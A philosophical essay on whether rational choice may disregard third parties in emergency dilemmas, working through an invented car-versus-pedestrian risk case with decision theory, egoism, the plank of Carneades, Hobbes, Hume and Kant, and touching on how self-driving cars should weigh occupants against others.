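# Should Rational Choice Ignore Morality in an Emergency, and How Should a Machine Decide?

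## What is an emergency dilemma, and what would it mean to set morality aside?

An emergency dilemma is a choice someone must make within seconds, with lives at stake, when the safest act for the person choosing endangers someone else. The philosophical question is whether a rational person may, or even must, think only of herself in such a case. Some people answer that rational choice never had anything to do with other people's welfare. Others think that it normally does, but that an emergency suspends the obligation to consider it. The question is now also practical, because engineers have to decide how machines that act under the same deadlines will choose.

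The road case, an invented example with invented numbers, has the bare structure. A car with one occupant is travelling fast when a lorry ahead sheds its load across the lane. A pedestrian is walking along the shoulder. The driver has time either to brake in lane or to swerve onto the shoulder, and the risks of death are these:

| Act | Occupant's risk | Pedestrian's risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
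| Brake in lane | 10% | 2% | 0.12 |
| Swerve onto the shoulder | 2% | 30% | 0.32 |

A driver who considers only her own column swerves, because that lowers her risk from 10% to 2%. An impartial driver, who gives every person's risk the same weight, adds the two columns and brakes, because swerving lowers the occupant's risk by 8 percentage points but raises the pedestrian's by 28. The sum is the expected number of deaths, whether or not the two deaths tend to happen together.

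Real cars may seldom face numbers like these. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given the physics of braking and tyre grip and how little a car would know at that moment. If that holds for the occupant's own risk, the 2% in the table is unrealistic and the conflict largely disappears from the road case. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, credits the philosopher Geoff Keeling with the reply that such cases are idealisations, like the ideal gas law, and are useful for making clear what our priorities are. The road case is used that way here, with numbers that make self-regarding and impartial choices differ rather than actual crash statistics.

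### The parts of a decision

Decision theorists break a choice into acts, states and outcomes. The acts here are braking and swerving. States are facts outside the agent's control that affect how things turn out, such as the grip of the tyres or whether the pedestrian jumps clear. An outcome is what an act leads to in a given state, and four of them matter: both people live, both die, only the occupant dies, only the pedestrian dies. The agent does not know the state, so she gives each outcome a probability on the supposition that she performs the act. She also gives it a utility, a number that is higher the more she prefers that outcome. The expected utility of an act, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines it, is the average of the utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

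EU(A) = Σ P(o if A) × U(o)

The sum runs over all the outcomes o, and the rule is to choose the act with the highest total.

The rational choice can depend on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a walker faces a 60% chance of rain. Being dry but burdened with an umbrella is worth 5 to her, being dry without one 10, and getting wet 0. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4, so she should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 8 and 2, her order of preference is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. For a driver who cares only about her own survival, only the order matters. There are just two results, alive or dead, and swerving has the higher expected utility whatever numbers she gives them, so long as she prefers being alive. If she also takes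 the pedestrian's survival into account, the sizes matter, because she must decide how much the pedestrian's death counts against her own.

The formula also rates a choice by what the agent had reason to expect. *Decision Theory FAQ* (crazy88, 2013) repeats a textbook example in which King Carl of Sweden sent 8,000 troops against a Russian army about ten times as large in 1700, and won because a blizzard blinded the Russians. In the textbook's terms, the decision was right because it ended well, but irrational because he had no good reason to expect victory. A driver who swerves and happens to miss the pedestrian was similarly lucky, but she still imposed a 30% risk.

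### Whose welfare goes into the sum

The formula doesn't specify whose good the utilities measure. A father who prefers his own death to his child's can still maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls decision theory in this form a "minimal account of rationality", which leaves open what people ought to want.

Narrow rationality is one way of assigning the numbers. The narrowly rational agent chooses the act that is best for herself, or for the one person she serves, and gives no weight to anyone else's welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sen's 1977 proposal that describing a person's psychology requires several rankings: one for narrow self-interest, one for self-interest widened by sympathy, and one for commitments that may conflict with both. Narrow rationality uses only the first. A driver who brakes because the sight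 of an injured pedestrian would torment her is already acting from sympathy.

A third party is anyone affected by the choice other than the agent and the person the agent serves. In the road case, the third party is the pedestrian. The agent multiplies a third party's risk by the welfare weight, w, before adding it to her own. Braking scores 0.10 + 0.02w and swerving scores 0.02 + 0.30w, and the lower score is better. An agent with w = 0 is narrow and swerves, while one with w = 1 is impartial and brakes. The scores are equal at w = 2/7, or about 0.29.

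So a driver who values the pedestrian's life at only a third of her own should still brake. That is considerable partiality, and many moral views allow some. Setting morality aside is more drastic. It means w = 0, so the driver would make the same choice even if the pedestrian's risk were 90% instead of 30%. This definition concerns how the acts are ranked, whatever the driver is thinking. Someone who brakes from habit, without thinking of anyone, has not followed the narrow ranking.

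A single weight represents morality only crudely. Many people believe in prohibitions that no sum of risks can express. Adding up two people's welfare also requires a common scale, which may not exist if utility only records each person's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares assuming such a scale to assuming that an A in differential equations equals an A in basket weaving. The road case avoids this problem by measuring both people's stakes as probabilities of dying. Although a weight cannot express the prohibitions, almost every moral view would require it to be above zero, and the narrow agent's is not.

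### What the word "emergency" bundles together

The legal philosopher Tanguay-Renaud (2009), in *Making Sense of ‘Public’ Emergencies*, defines an emergency as a situation that threatens significant harm and in which somebody must act fast to prevent or limit that harm. He adds that emergencies are "often unforeseen", which leaves room for some that everybody foresaw. Sorell's *Emergencies and Politics* gives nearly the same definition. The definition used by Ayn Rand, the novelist and defender of egoism, is narrower. In the passage that opens the Ayn Rand Lexicon's *Emergencies* entry, she defines an emergency as an unchosen, unexpected event of limited duration that creates conditions in which people cannot survive, such as a flood or a shipwreck.

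The idea of an emergency mixes at least five features: a short deadline, high stakes, irreversibility, surprise, and danger to the agent. A situation can easily have some of these without the others. An ambulance crew has little time and lives are at stake, but the crew expects emergencies and is usually safe. A household that hears on Monday of a flood due on Friday is in danger but has four days to think. A bank clerk who freezes an account on suspicion of fraud has to be quick, but can undo it the next morning. Urgency is also separate from importance. Porter (2024), in *Enacted appreciation and the meta-normative structure of urgency*, points out that people sometimes invite criticism for neglecting the urgency of their situation even when their response seems adequate.

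Not every emergency is a dilemma. In *Moral Dilemmas*, Demaree-Cotton and Kahane imagine someone on the way to meet a friend for coffee who sees a child collapse in the street. The event is sudden and grave, and stopping to help would break a promise, but it would sound ridiculous to call this a real moral dilemma. They reserve the term for situations in which there is a strong moral reason against every option and it is fitting to feel torn. They describe a soldier who must leave injured civilians to die because helping them would risk his comrades' lives. He faces a dilemma even if he is sure what he ought to do.

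From here on, an emergency dilemma means an unforeseen choice with a deadline too short for full deliberation, grave and irreversible stakes, and a conflict between the agent's good and a third party's. "Unforeseen" applies to the particular event. Every driver knows that lorries sometimes shed their loads, and so can choose a rule in advance, even though nobody knew that this lorry would do so on this bend. Keeping these features separate also helps in judging arguments, because a defence of self-regarding choice based on the short deadline does not apply to the household with four days' warning.

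### Why this is not the trolley problem

The trolley problem, the best-known thought experiment about choosing who dies, has a different structure. In Philippa Foot's version, which Thomson (1985) takes up in *The Trolley Problem*, the driver of a trolley with failed brakes can run down five workmen on the track ahead or turn onto a spur and kill one. Thomson adds a bystander who can turn the trolley by throwing a switch, and a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up a healthy young man for his organs. She asks why the bystander may turn the trolley but the surgeon may not operate, when each would kill one person to save five.

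The chooser in a trolley problem is safe. The bystander's risk of death is zero whether or not he throws the switch, so the two acts are equally rational in the narrow sense, unless he worries about prosecution. The trolley problem is a question within morality, about how to treat third parties whose interests conflict. In an emergency dilemma, the chooser has something to lose, and the dispute is over whether third parties count at all.

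Thomson later moved closer to that dispute in "Turning the Trolley" (2008). According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, she gives the bystander the further option of turning the trolley onto himself, which would be admirable but not morally required. He may not turn it onto the lone workman instead, because he would then be making someone else bear the harm of his good deed. She suspects that he also may not do so in the original case, where he cannot sacrifice himself. The driver who swerves in the road case also shifts harm onto someone else, and she has no rescue of five people to weigh against it.

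The tunnel problem, invented by the philosopher Jason Millar, is closer to the road case. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem* describes a driverless car approaching a tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child wanders into its path. The car can kill the child or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill the person inside. Here the occupant's life is at stake. The drawback is that either choice causes one certain death, so an impartial agent is indifferent, and anyone who gives the child a welfare weight even slightly below 1 sides with the occupant. Someone who counts the child at nine-tenths of the occupant's value therefore acts the same as someone who counts the child at nothing, whereas in the road case they act differently.

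Trolley cases also leave out much that matters on a road. Nyholm lists the main omissions. Outcomes in trolley cases are certain, while real drivers face risks. The cases also set aside questions of legal and moral responsibility. Finally, nobody in them is at fault for the danger, whereas in traffic it may be fair to make a reckless person bear more of the risk. The road case restores the risks but keeps the simplification about fault, so the occupant and the pedestrian are equally blameless.

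### Three arguments for leaving other people out

There are three ways to defend the driver who swerves without counting the pedestrian:

1. According to the argument from rationality, to choose rationally is to choose what is best for oneself, so other people's welfare never belonged in the sum.
2. According to the argument from emergencies, people must consider others in normal conditions, and an emergency lifts that requirement.
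3. According to the argument from time, nobody can weigh other people's welfare before the deadline, so the agent has to leave it out.

People who defend self-regarding choice in a crisis tend to shift between these arguments, but each rests on a different premise. The argument from rationality doesn't depend on there being an emergency, so if it is sound, it applies to choosing a holiday as much as to a crash. The argument from emergencies doesn't require a shortage of time, so castaways with a week's supply of water could appeal to it. Even someone who believes that morality always binds in full could accept the argument from time, if they doubt that a driver can work out what morality requires in one second.

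Refuting one of these arguments therefore does not refute the other two. Suppose a philosopher proves that a rational person can care about strangers for their own sake. A driver can accept the proof and still say that the duty to do so lapsed when the load hit the road, or that she had no time to act on it. The arguments also differ in how much they would establish. If rationality consists in pursuing one's own good, the driver *must* swerve, and braking would be a mistake. If an emergency only lifts a requirement, she may either swerve or brake.

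All three arguments most naturally concern a person with her own life to protect. A car's control software, on the usual view, has no welfare, so it cannot be selfish as a frightened driver can. It can be narrow only on somebody's behalf. Nyholm recounts that an interviewer at the 2016 Paris motor show asked Christoph von Hugo, a Mercedes representative, how the company would program its self-driving cars for accidents. He answered that they would always prioritise their owners. In the road case, a car following that policy would swerve if its owner were inside.

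Self-preservation cannot justify such a policy, since the software has no self to preserve. The policy's defenders need to explain why the machine should serve only one person, and which person that should be. The owner of a driverless taxi is not the passenger, and the manufacturer has interests of its own. The engineers who write the procedure are not in the driver's predicament either, because they write it months before the lorry sheds its load and are in no danger from it.

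## Does rationality require counting only one's own welfare?

The argument from rationality has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility.
2. An agent's utility is her own welfare.
3. So a rational agent gives other people's welfare no weight of its own, and considers it only where it affects hers.

A driver who accepts that rationality requires counting only her own welfare might still brake, because she fears prison or because the pedestrian is the only doctor for miles and she expects to need one. She is then treating the pedestrian as a means to her own good, and she would swerve on a deserted road where nobody would ever find out.

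The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Decision theorists have formal arguments for maximising expected utility, but these arguments don't show that utility is welfare. The two are easy to confuse because "utility" is a common word for both a person's wellbeing and the numbers in the formula.

### What the axioms require

Decision theorists start from an agent's preferences and derive her utilities from them. Nida-Rümelin (2005), in *Entscheidungstheorie und Ethik*, describes the conditions these preferences must meet. They must be complete, so that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. They must also be transitive, so that if she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z. Both conditions apply to gambles as well as to sure outcomes. Further conditions concern how gambles combine. The best known, independence,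 requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefer a coin toss between A and C to one between B and C. A theorem shows that if an agent meets all the conditions, there are numbers, her utilities, such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

These conditions are about whether preferences fit together, and they are silent on what the preferences are for. In the road case, a driver with welfare weight w could give a utility of 0 to both people living, −1 to her own death alone, −w to the pedestrian's death alone and −(1 + w) to both deaths. The expected utilities of braking and swerving are then the scores from the road case with a minus sign in front. Whatever the value of w, she has a complete and transitive ranking of every gamble over the four outcomes, and the ranking satisfies independence. Only her choice changes:

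| Welfare weight w | Braking: 0.10 + 0.02w | Swerving: 0.02 + 0.30w | Choice (lower score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (wants the pedestrian dead) | 0.08 | −0.28 | Swerve |
| 0 (narrow) | 0.10 | 0.02 | Swerve |
| 0.1 | 0.102 | 0.05 | Swerve |
| 2/7 (about 0.29) | 0.106 | 0.106 | Either |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.17 | Brake |
| 1 (impartial) | 0.12 | 0.32 | Brake |

The threshold of 2/7 is the reduction in the driver's risk from swerving (8 percentage points) divided by the increase in the pedestrian's risk (28 points). If braking carried a 30% risk for the driver instead of 10%, the reduction would also be 28 points, the threshold would be 1, and even an impartial driver could swerve.

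If rationality required only satisfying the axioms, the malicious driver in the top row, the narrow driver, and the impartial driver would all be equally rational. The axioms do exclude some drivers. A driver who preferred braking to swerving, swerving to scraping along a crash barrier, and scraping along the barrier to braking would be irrational, no matter whose welfare she cared about.

Someone can also be coherent without weighing risks at all. Nida-Rümelin imagines a person who would prefer the result of a theft to the result of acting honestly, but who acts honestly because stealing is wrong. Her preferences among results are transitive and so are her preferences among acts, although the two rankings differ. Standard decision theory cannot account for her preferences, because it treats an act as only the probabilities of its consequences. Nida-Rümelin considers this a fault in the theory,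 since there is no reason to think everyone who respects the commandment against stealing is irrational. By the same reasoning, a driver who would never shift danger onto a bystander, however the risks compared, could be coherent.

Economists have disagreed about how far to restrict the motives in their models. Isaac (1995), in *Morality, Maximization, and Economic Behavior*, quotes Lionel Robbins, who held that economic agents could be "pure egoists, pure altruists, pure ascetics, pure sensualists" or, more likely, mixtures. Francis Edgeworth's first principle of economics was that every agent acts only from self-interest. Isaac has some sympathy with Edgeworth, because an economist who may appeal to any motive can explain any behaviour afterwards by inventing a new source of utility, and the theory then predicts nothing. This is a reason to keep a model simple, but it doesn't show that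 a person with more motives than the model allows is making a mistake. Isaac also thinks the evidence of moral motives in economic life is too strong for Edgeworth's restriction.

### Can utility simply mean welfare?

The second premise can be made true by definition if a person's welfare consists in getting whatever she prefers. Her utility is then her welfare, but a driver with w = 1 also promotes her own "welfare" when she brakes for a stranger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) compares two soldiers. One throws himself on a grenade to save the others, while the other pushes somebody else onto it to save himself. Each does what he most wants, so on this definition they are equally selfish. A defender of the driver who swerves needs a definition of "welfare" on which the first soldier sacrificed his own.

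Sen's idea of commitment depends on the same distinction. A driver who brakes even though she is certain she would sleep soundly after swerving has chosen what she expects to be worse for herself. Peacock (2019) writes in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* that commitment interested Sen more than sympathy did because it is a greater threat to the orthodox theory of rational choice. The orthodox theory can account for sympathy, since people who act from it feel better for doing so, but commitment means that people don't always choose what makes them better off.

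Sen (1977), in a passage of *Rational Fools* that Bayesian Heresy's *Rational Fools* (2007) reproduces, says there is little merit in debating the proper definition of rationality. He objects to the assumption that people pursue self-interest in every act. Anyone is free to call such behaviour rational, but the label doesn't make the assumption more acceptable.

That assumption is close to psychological egoism, the theory that each person's only ultimate aim is her own welfare. If it were true, the second premise would at least describe everybody's actual utilities. People who feel more empathy help more, and the psychologist Daniel Batson tested whether they do so for their own benefit. If they help to end their own distress, they should help less when they can easily escape it, but in his experiments they didn't. They also didn't help less when they believed nobody would know what they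 had done, which counts against fear of disapproval as their motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for quibbles, for instance that the participants may not have believed that leaving the room would end their distress, but calls the results very bad news for psychological egoism.

Gregory Kavka's "predominant egoism" is a weaker theory that survives these objections. It holds that people rarely act unselfishly, and then mostly for friends and family, for favourite causes, or where the sacrifice is small and the gain to others large. Raising one's own risk of death by 8 percentage points for a stranger is not a small sacrifice, so Kavka's theory gives some reason to expect that many drivers would swerve. But how most people behave doesn't settle what is rational. Imprudence is also common, and egoists don't conclude that it is therefore rational.

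### Rational egoism and its best defence

The premise can still be a claim about what people ought to pursue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines rational egoism as the view that I ought to do something if and only if, and because, it maximises my self-interest. This "ought" isn't specifically moral. In this strong form, which Ayn Rand held, it would be irrational for the driver to brake instead of swerving. In a weaker form, serving one's own interest is always enough to make an act rational, but other acts can be rational too, so the driver could rationally swerve or brake.

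David Hume's account of reason does not support the strong egoist, though it is an obvious one to cite for the view that reason gives us no grounds for helping strangers. In "Of the influencing motives of the will", a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argues that reason only discovers facts and connections between causes and effects. A desire can therefore be unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist or leads someone to choose means that won't achieve the end. Without such a mistake, no desire is contrary to reason, not even that of someone who prefers "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". Hume's next two examples are quoted less often. He writes that it is equally not contrary to reason to choose one's own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the least uneasiness, or to prefer one's own lesser good to one's greater.

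So on Hume's view, no driver in the table, including the narrow one, violates a rule of reason. He is more permissive than modern decision theorists, who at least require consistency. He also explains why self-preservation can feel like a dictate of reason. Some desires are so calm that people mistake them for conclusions of reason, and his examples include "the love of life" as well as benevolence and kindness to children.

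The best defence of egoism comes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who was largely a utilitarian. In *Methods of Ethics*, he points out that an egoist needn't call his own happiness good as part of the good of the universe, a claim that would raise the problem that everyone else's happiness is part of that good too. Sidgwick thinks it would be contrary to common sense to deny that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental". Each person is concerned with the quality of his own existence in a way that he is not concerned with anyone else's, and Sidgwick doesn't see how anybody could prove that this distinction is irrelevant to what a person should ultimately aim at. In the road case, only one of the two possible deaths would be the end of everything for the driver, but this fact has no special importance in an impartial sum.

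The usual objection to egoism is that it is arbitrary. Someone who set out to maximise the welfare of only blue-eyed people would have to explain what is special about blue eyes. By the same reasoning, an egoist would have to explain what is special about himself. He can reply that people accept "because it will make me better off" as a reason without asking why that matters, whereas they do ask about the blue eyes. I think most readers will find this reply somewhat persuasive.

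It is harder to explain how the separateness of persons could support counting only one's own welfare. My memories, my history and my direct access to my own feelings do distinguish me from other people, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, utilitarians accept these facts and still recommend impartiality. The driver also belongs to a family, a country and a species, whose welfare could be favoured instead of the individual's, and Sidgwick thought it arbitrary to favour any of those. An egoist can also point out that cooperating with others usually benefits oneself, an argument that David Gauthier developed, but the pedestrian on the shoulder has nothing to offer in return for the driver's life.

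### Why favour oneself but not the present?

An egoist asks why he should give up his own happiness for someone else's greater happiness. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) attacks egoism with a parallel question taken from Sidgwick: why should the egoist give up a pleasure now for a greater one in the future?

The egoist believes in prudence. Suppose someone doesn't care now whether she will have a pension, but will care a great deal at seventy. The egoist says she ought to pay into one now, because all the parts of her life count equally. She can reply that she doesn't have that desire now. If she may ignore desires because they belong to somebody else, the egoist has to explain why she may not also ignore desires because they belong to another time.

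Parfit compares three theories. Impartial morality allows no favouritism towards oneself or the present. What he calls the present-aim theory, on which what I have most reason to do depends on what I want or value now, allows both. Egoism allows favouritism towards oneself but not towards the present, which makes it a hybrid, open to attack from both sides. If the egoist says that a good is equally important whenever it comes, the moralist will add that it is equally important whoever gets it. If the egoist says that he has to decide from his own point of view, the present-aim theorist will add that he has to decide from his own point of view *now*.

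Parfit finds it quite defensible to care more about oneself, but he rejects the claim that this must always be a person's dominant concern, because it is no less rational to care more about the people one loves, or about a cause. A driver who wants the pedestrian to live more than she wants to lower her own risk therefore makes no mistake by braking, even though braking is worse for her. Prudence, like morality, is an extra demand, and the present-aim theorist does without it. The argument therefore also deprives egoists of a rhetorical advantage, since they often present self-interest as the default and morality as an extra demand that needs special justification.

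Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, replies that egoists have no special need to defend treating persons and times differently. Parfit treats pain as rationally important and the smell of eucalyptus as unimportant, and gives no argument for the difference because he thinks it obvious, so the dispute rests on intuition. Adams's reply fairly answers the charge that the hybrid is unstable, but it is less useful for showing that egoism is true, because egoism does rather badly on intuition alone. A. C. Ewing noted that an egoist has to deny that a child's drowning is, by itself, any reason to save her.

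### Do other people's interests give reasons directly?

Thomas Nagel tried to show that other people's welfare gives us reasons to act. My reason to stop my own pain plausibly comes from how the pain feels, and it doesn't feel worse because it is mine. Another person's pain feels bad in the same way, so I have a reason to stop that too. In the road case, the pedestrian's death would be bad for the same sort of reason as the driver's, and it counts for the driver even if she doesn't like him or expect anything from him.

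Parfit reports that Nagel first argued for a stronger claim, that no reason is a reason for only one person. If that were right, the driver would have as much reason to protect the pedestrian as herself, and w would have to be 1. Nagel later accepted that some reasons are reasons only for a particular person. This lets the driver favor herself somewhat, but not set w at zero. The egoist can still reject the first step by insisting that his pain matters because it is his, and it is hard to see what could persuade him otherwise except the example itself.

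Sidgwick found both sides convincing. He thought it as clear as any axiom of arithmetic that he should do what promotes the good of everyone, and he also thought it irrational to sacrifice his own happiness to any other end. Only a God who rewarded duty could guarantee that the two never conflict, and he couldn't find any self-evident proof that such a God exists. Without that proof, he concluded, practical reason in a real conflict is "divided against itself", and some non-rational impulse has to decide. Philosophers call this the dualism of practical reason. For the driver, this means that rationality neither requires nor forbids swerving, and that fear or sympathy will decide what she does.

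Later philosophers have tried to do better. O'Neill, in *Sidgwick on Practical Reason*, discusses John Skorupski's claim that there is no dualism, because practical reason has many principles if understood broadly and only one if understood narrowly. Parfit (2016), in *Conflicting reasons*, argues that self-interested and impartial reasons can be compared, though only imprecisely. He holds that impartial reasons decisively outweigh many self-interested ones, but that people often have sufficient reason to do what is better for themselves and worse overall. On a view like this, w has no exact threshold. A driver facing 8 points against 28 might be in the imprecise region, but a driver who could cut her own risk by one point by adding 90 to a stranger's would not be. Smith, in *Desires, values, reasons, and the dualism of practical reason*, doubts that Parfit is entitled to his view, because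 his theory of reasons seems to favour a dualism like Sidgwick's.

Of these positions, only strong egoism implies that the driver must swerve, and it has the weakest support. The claim that she *may* swerve is much harder to refute. Hume and Sidgwick would both accept it, for different reasons.

### The drowning child and the valid choice

A fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, shows how much someone concedes by calling a selfish choice valid. It adapts Peter Singer's thought experiment, in which a passer-by can save a child from drowning in a pond but would ruin their clothes. In Yudkowsky's version, a teacher called the Watcher asks a class whether it would be right to save the child if the clothes were worth dozens of hours of work. Every pupil says yes except a boy named Keltham, who thinks it would be acceptable to spend fifteen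 seconds taking the clothes off first.

Keltham's classmates partly persuade him by pointing out that help might not come, that the delay might kill the child, and that the rescuer could bill the parents' insurance. The Watcher then asks them to suppose that no insurer would pay. Keltham goes back to undressing first, unless the child looks about to go under, and says he might make another exception if the death would be permanent. The Watcher tells the class that Keltham's choice is valid given his utility function, and that they were wrong to try to persuade him that he was making an objective error.

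The Watcher is right about consistency, since Keltham has a ranking and follows it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that he would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of his own death to save the clothes, and believes that fifteen seconds' delay adds 1 percentage point to the child's risk. Undressing first then makes sense only if he gives the child's life less than a hundredth of the weight of his own. If he thinks the delay adds almost nothing, he could undress first even if he gave the child's life nearly the same weight as his own. His classmates made progress when they argued about the delay and the insurance, which are matters of fact, as Hume would have expected.

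Keltham isn't an example of narrow rationality, though. He gives up his suit when the danger to the child is great enough, so he gives the child's welfare some weight. He is also in no danger himself. If it is valid to weigh a suit against a child's risk, it must be valid for a driver to weigh her own life against a pedestrian's, but weighing both lives is different from ignoring the pedestrian's.

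The verdict also depends on the phrase "given his own utility function". The same verdict would apply to a boy who enjoyed watching children drown, provided that his preferences were consistent. Nagel would say that such a boy is overlooking a reason that exists whatever he wants, and the Watcher offers no argument against that. The Watcher's main lesson is that the other pupils shouldn't feel pressured by a parable into suppressing the selfish part of themselves. He adds that most people's selfish and unselfish parts don't behave like terms in a utility function, since few people choose with the regularity that would require. An agent who valued apples 1% more than oranges would pick the apple a million times out of a million, just as a driver with a weight slightly above 2/7 would brake every time she faced the road case.

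The Watcher also doesn't say whether anyone else has to tolerate Keltham's choice. The child's parents could accept that he was consistent and still hold that he wronged their child by stopping to undress. Likewise, a driver can show that her preferences satisfy every axiom without answering a pedestrian's complaint that she had no right to endanger him.

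## Does an emergency lift moral requirements?

Someone who uses the argument from emergencies to defend the driver can accept that the pedestrian would normally have a good complaint, and deny only that it holds in an emergency.

A defence of this kind can claim either a justification or an excuse. On Marshall's rough definitions in *Life or Death on a Plank* (2005), a justified act is permissible, while an excused act is impermissible and the agent is responsible for it, but nobody should blame or punish her. The pedestrian was unlucky if the driver had a justification, but if she had only an excuse, she wronged him and he may resent it. Pity for a frightened driver supports only an excuse, and the argument from emergencies has to establish a justification because its conclusion is that she *may* swerve.

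### The plank of Carneades

The oldest example in this debate comes from Carneades, a sceptic who led Plato's Academy in the second century BC. Lactantius reports it in *The Divine Institutes*, a Christian work of the early fourth century. A shipwrecked man, far out at sea with no witnesses, sees somebody weaker holding a plank. Carneades argues that a wise man would push the other off and save himself, and that a man who would rather die than use violence is just but foolish. He applies the same reasoning to a soldier in a rout who could escape by throwing a wounded comrade off his horse.

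For Carneades, the bans on killing and on taking another person's property stay in force even in an emergency, and the soldier who takes the horse is wise "but also wicked". The plank case therefore belongs with the argument from rationality, since Carneades argues that justice leaves the person who practises it worse off.

Lactantius replies that the just man would rather die than kill, and that this doesn't make him a fool. He argues that people admire the Pythagorean who offered his life as surety for a friend, so they can hardly despise someone who dies to stay innocent. Part of this reply depends on rewards after death, the guarantee Sidgwick looked for and couldn't prove. The rest depends on a definition of wisdom that includes knowing it is wrong to injure people, and Lactantius admits he has refuted Carneades more by definition than by argument.

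Cicero also discusses the plank in a passage of *On Duties* that Futility Closet (2024) quotes. He reports the view of Hecaton, a Stoic, that a wise man may not take the plank even from a fool. The ship's owner can't claim it either, because the ship belongs to the passengers until they arrive. If two wise men reach for the same plank, the one whose life is less valuable should give way, and if their lives are equally valuable, they should settle it as if by lot. So the shipwreck overrides the owner's claim, but no one may take the plank by force.

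The plank case also supports self-preference more strongly than the road case. One of the two men will drown whatever happens. Taking the plank lowers the taker's risk by 100 percentage points and raises the other man's by as much, so the threshold for the welfare weight is 1, compared with 2/7 for the driver. If weights were all that mattered, someone who valued her own life at twice a stranger's, a weight of 1/2, could take the plank but would have to brake on the road.

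### Hobbes and Hume on what lapses

Thomas Hobbes comes closer to supporting the argument. In "Of Crimes, Excuses, and Extenuations," a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651; Standard Ebooks edition), he writes that a man is totally excused if the terror of immediate death compels him to break the law, because no law can oblige anyone to abandon his own preservation. Even under a law that demanded this, the man would reason that he will die now if he obeys and later if he disobeys, so disobeying gains him time. Hobbes extends the excuse to a starving man who takes food by force or stealth, and to someone who snatches another man's sword to defend himself.

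Hobbes uses "excuse" to mean something that proves an apparent crime was not a crime, and he thinks only the removal of the law's obligation can do that. This is closer to what we now call a justification. The obligation that lapses is the one to obey the state's laws, including the law against theft, and his wording makes no exception for killing.

Hobbes restricts the exemption in other ways. The person must fear bodily harm and see no other way to escape it. Killing someone who seems likely to attack later is a crime if there is time to ask the authorities for protection. Sudden passion is never a total excuse, because a person could have deliberated about keeping the law at any time since she learned of it. A driver who has a 90% chance of surviving if she brakes hardly faces immediate death with only one way out. Hobbes's reasoning also concerns what she owes the state. The pedestrian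 keeps the same right of self-preservation, so he has no duty to stay in her path.

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argues that the rules of justice, mainly those of property and promises, bind people only because they are useful. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would need them. If a society were so short of necessities that most of its members would die however carefully they lived, keeping the rules would do no good. As an example, he asks whether it is a crime to grab any means of safety after a shipwreck, regardless of who owned it, and expects the reader to answer no.

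For Hume, property rights lapse in a shipwreck, and promises presumably lapse with them. Someone who takes a stranger's lifebelt from the deck needs no excuse, because the rule she seems to break no longer applies. But Hume limits her to the means that prudence "can dictate, or humanity permit". He treats humanity as a separate virtue from justice. Later in the section he writes that humanity would oblige us to be gentle even to creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment, though we would owe them no justice. He lets a virtuous man consider nothing but self-preservation only when the man has fallen among ruffians, who no longer deserve his concern.

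Hume's argument would justify the driver smashing through a farmer's fence to save herself. It does not justify endangering the pedestrian on the shoulder, because he is not a ruffian and traffic rules are still useful after one lorry sheds its load.

### Kant on the supposed right of necessity

Immanuel Kant rejected the argument in *The Science of Right* (1797). He describes the "right of necessity" as a supposed right to kill someone who has done me no harm when my own life is in danger, and he considers it a contradiction. He argues that the man on the plank has attacked nobody, so the killer can't plead self-defence, and that no necessity could make a wrong act lawful. Messner (2024), in *Tracing the Permission to Act in Necessity in the Germanic Tradition*, cites this as an important objection to any legal entitlement to act in necessity.

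Kant nevertheless thinks that no criminal law could impose the death penalty on the man who takes the plank, because the threat of an uncertain execution could not overcome the fear of certain drowning. The killer is blameworthy but exempt from punishment. In Kant's view, jurists who spoke of a right of necessity saw that a court wouldn't punish the act and wrongly concluded that it was lawful. On his account, an emergency lifts no requirement, whether about property, promises or killing.

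His argument about deterrence works less well on the road, where the driver isn't facing certain death. Suppose that a driver who cares only about herself is sure to go to prison if the pedestrian dies, and that she considers prison half as bad as death. Swerving lowers her risk of death by 8 percentage points but raises her chance of prison by about 28, which is as bad for her as a 14-point increase in her risk of death, so she should brake. The law can therefore give her a reason that it couldn't give the drowning man. Any penalty more than about 2/7 as bad as death would be enough to make braking better for her, which is the same threshold as for the welfare weight.

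The philosopher Arthur Ripstein defends Kant's treatment of the plank as a point about the logic of threats, whatever drowning sailors actually think. He argues that the law guides people by giving them reasons, and no penalty could give the sailor a reason to let himself drown. Marshall objects that someone might consider a shameful death by execution worse than an honourable one at sea. He also argues that if the law can't give the sailor a reason, it seems to follow that the law has no jurisdiction over him, not that he broke it and has an excuse. Marshall adds that people could still criticise the sailor morally.

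### What Rand wrote about emergencies

*The Ethics of Emergencies* (Rand, 1964) argues that the moral standard and basic principles stay the same in all conditions, and only their application differs. People often misremember the essay as suspending morality in a crisis, and Ayn Rand's egoism might seem to support the driver who swerves. But she writes that one should volunteer to help strangers *only* in emergencies, so an emergency adds a reason to help them. A man caught in a shipwreck should help save his fellow passengers, though not at the expense of his own life.

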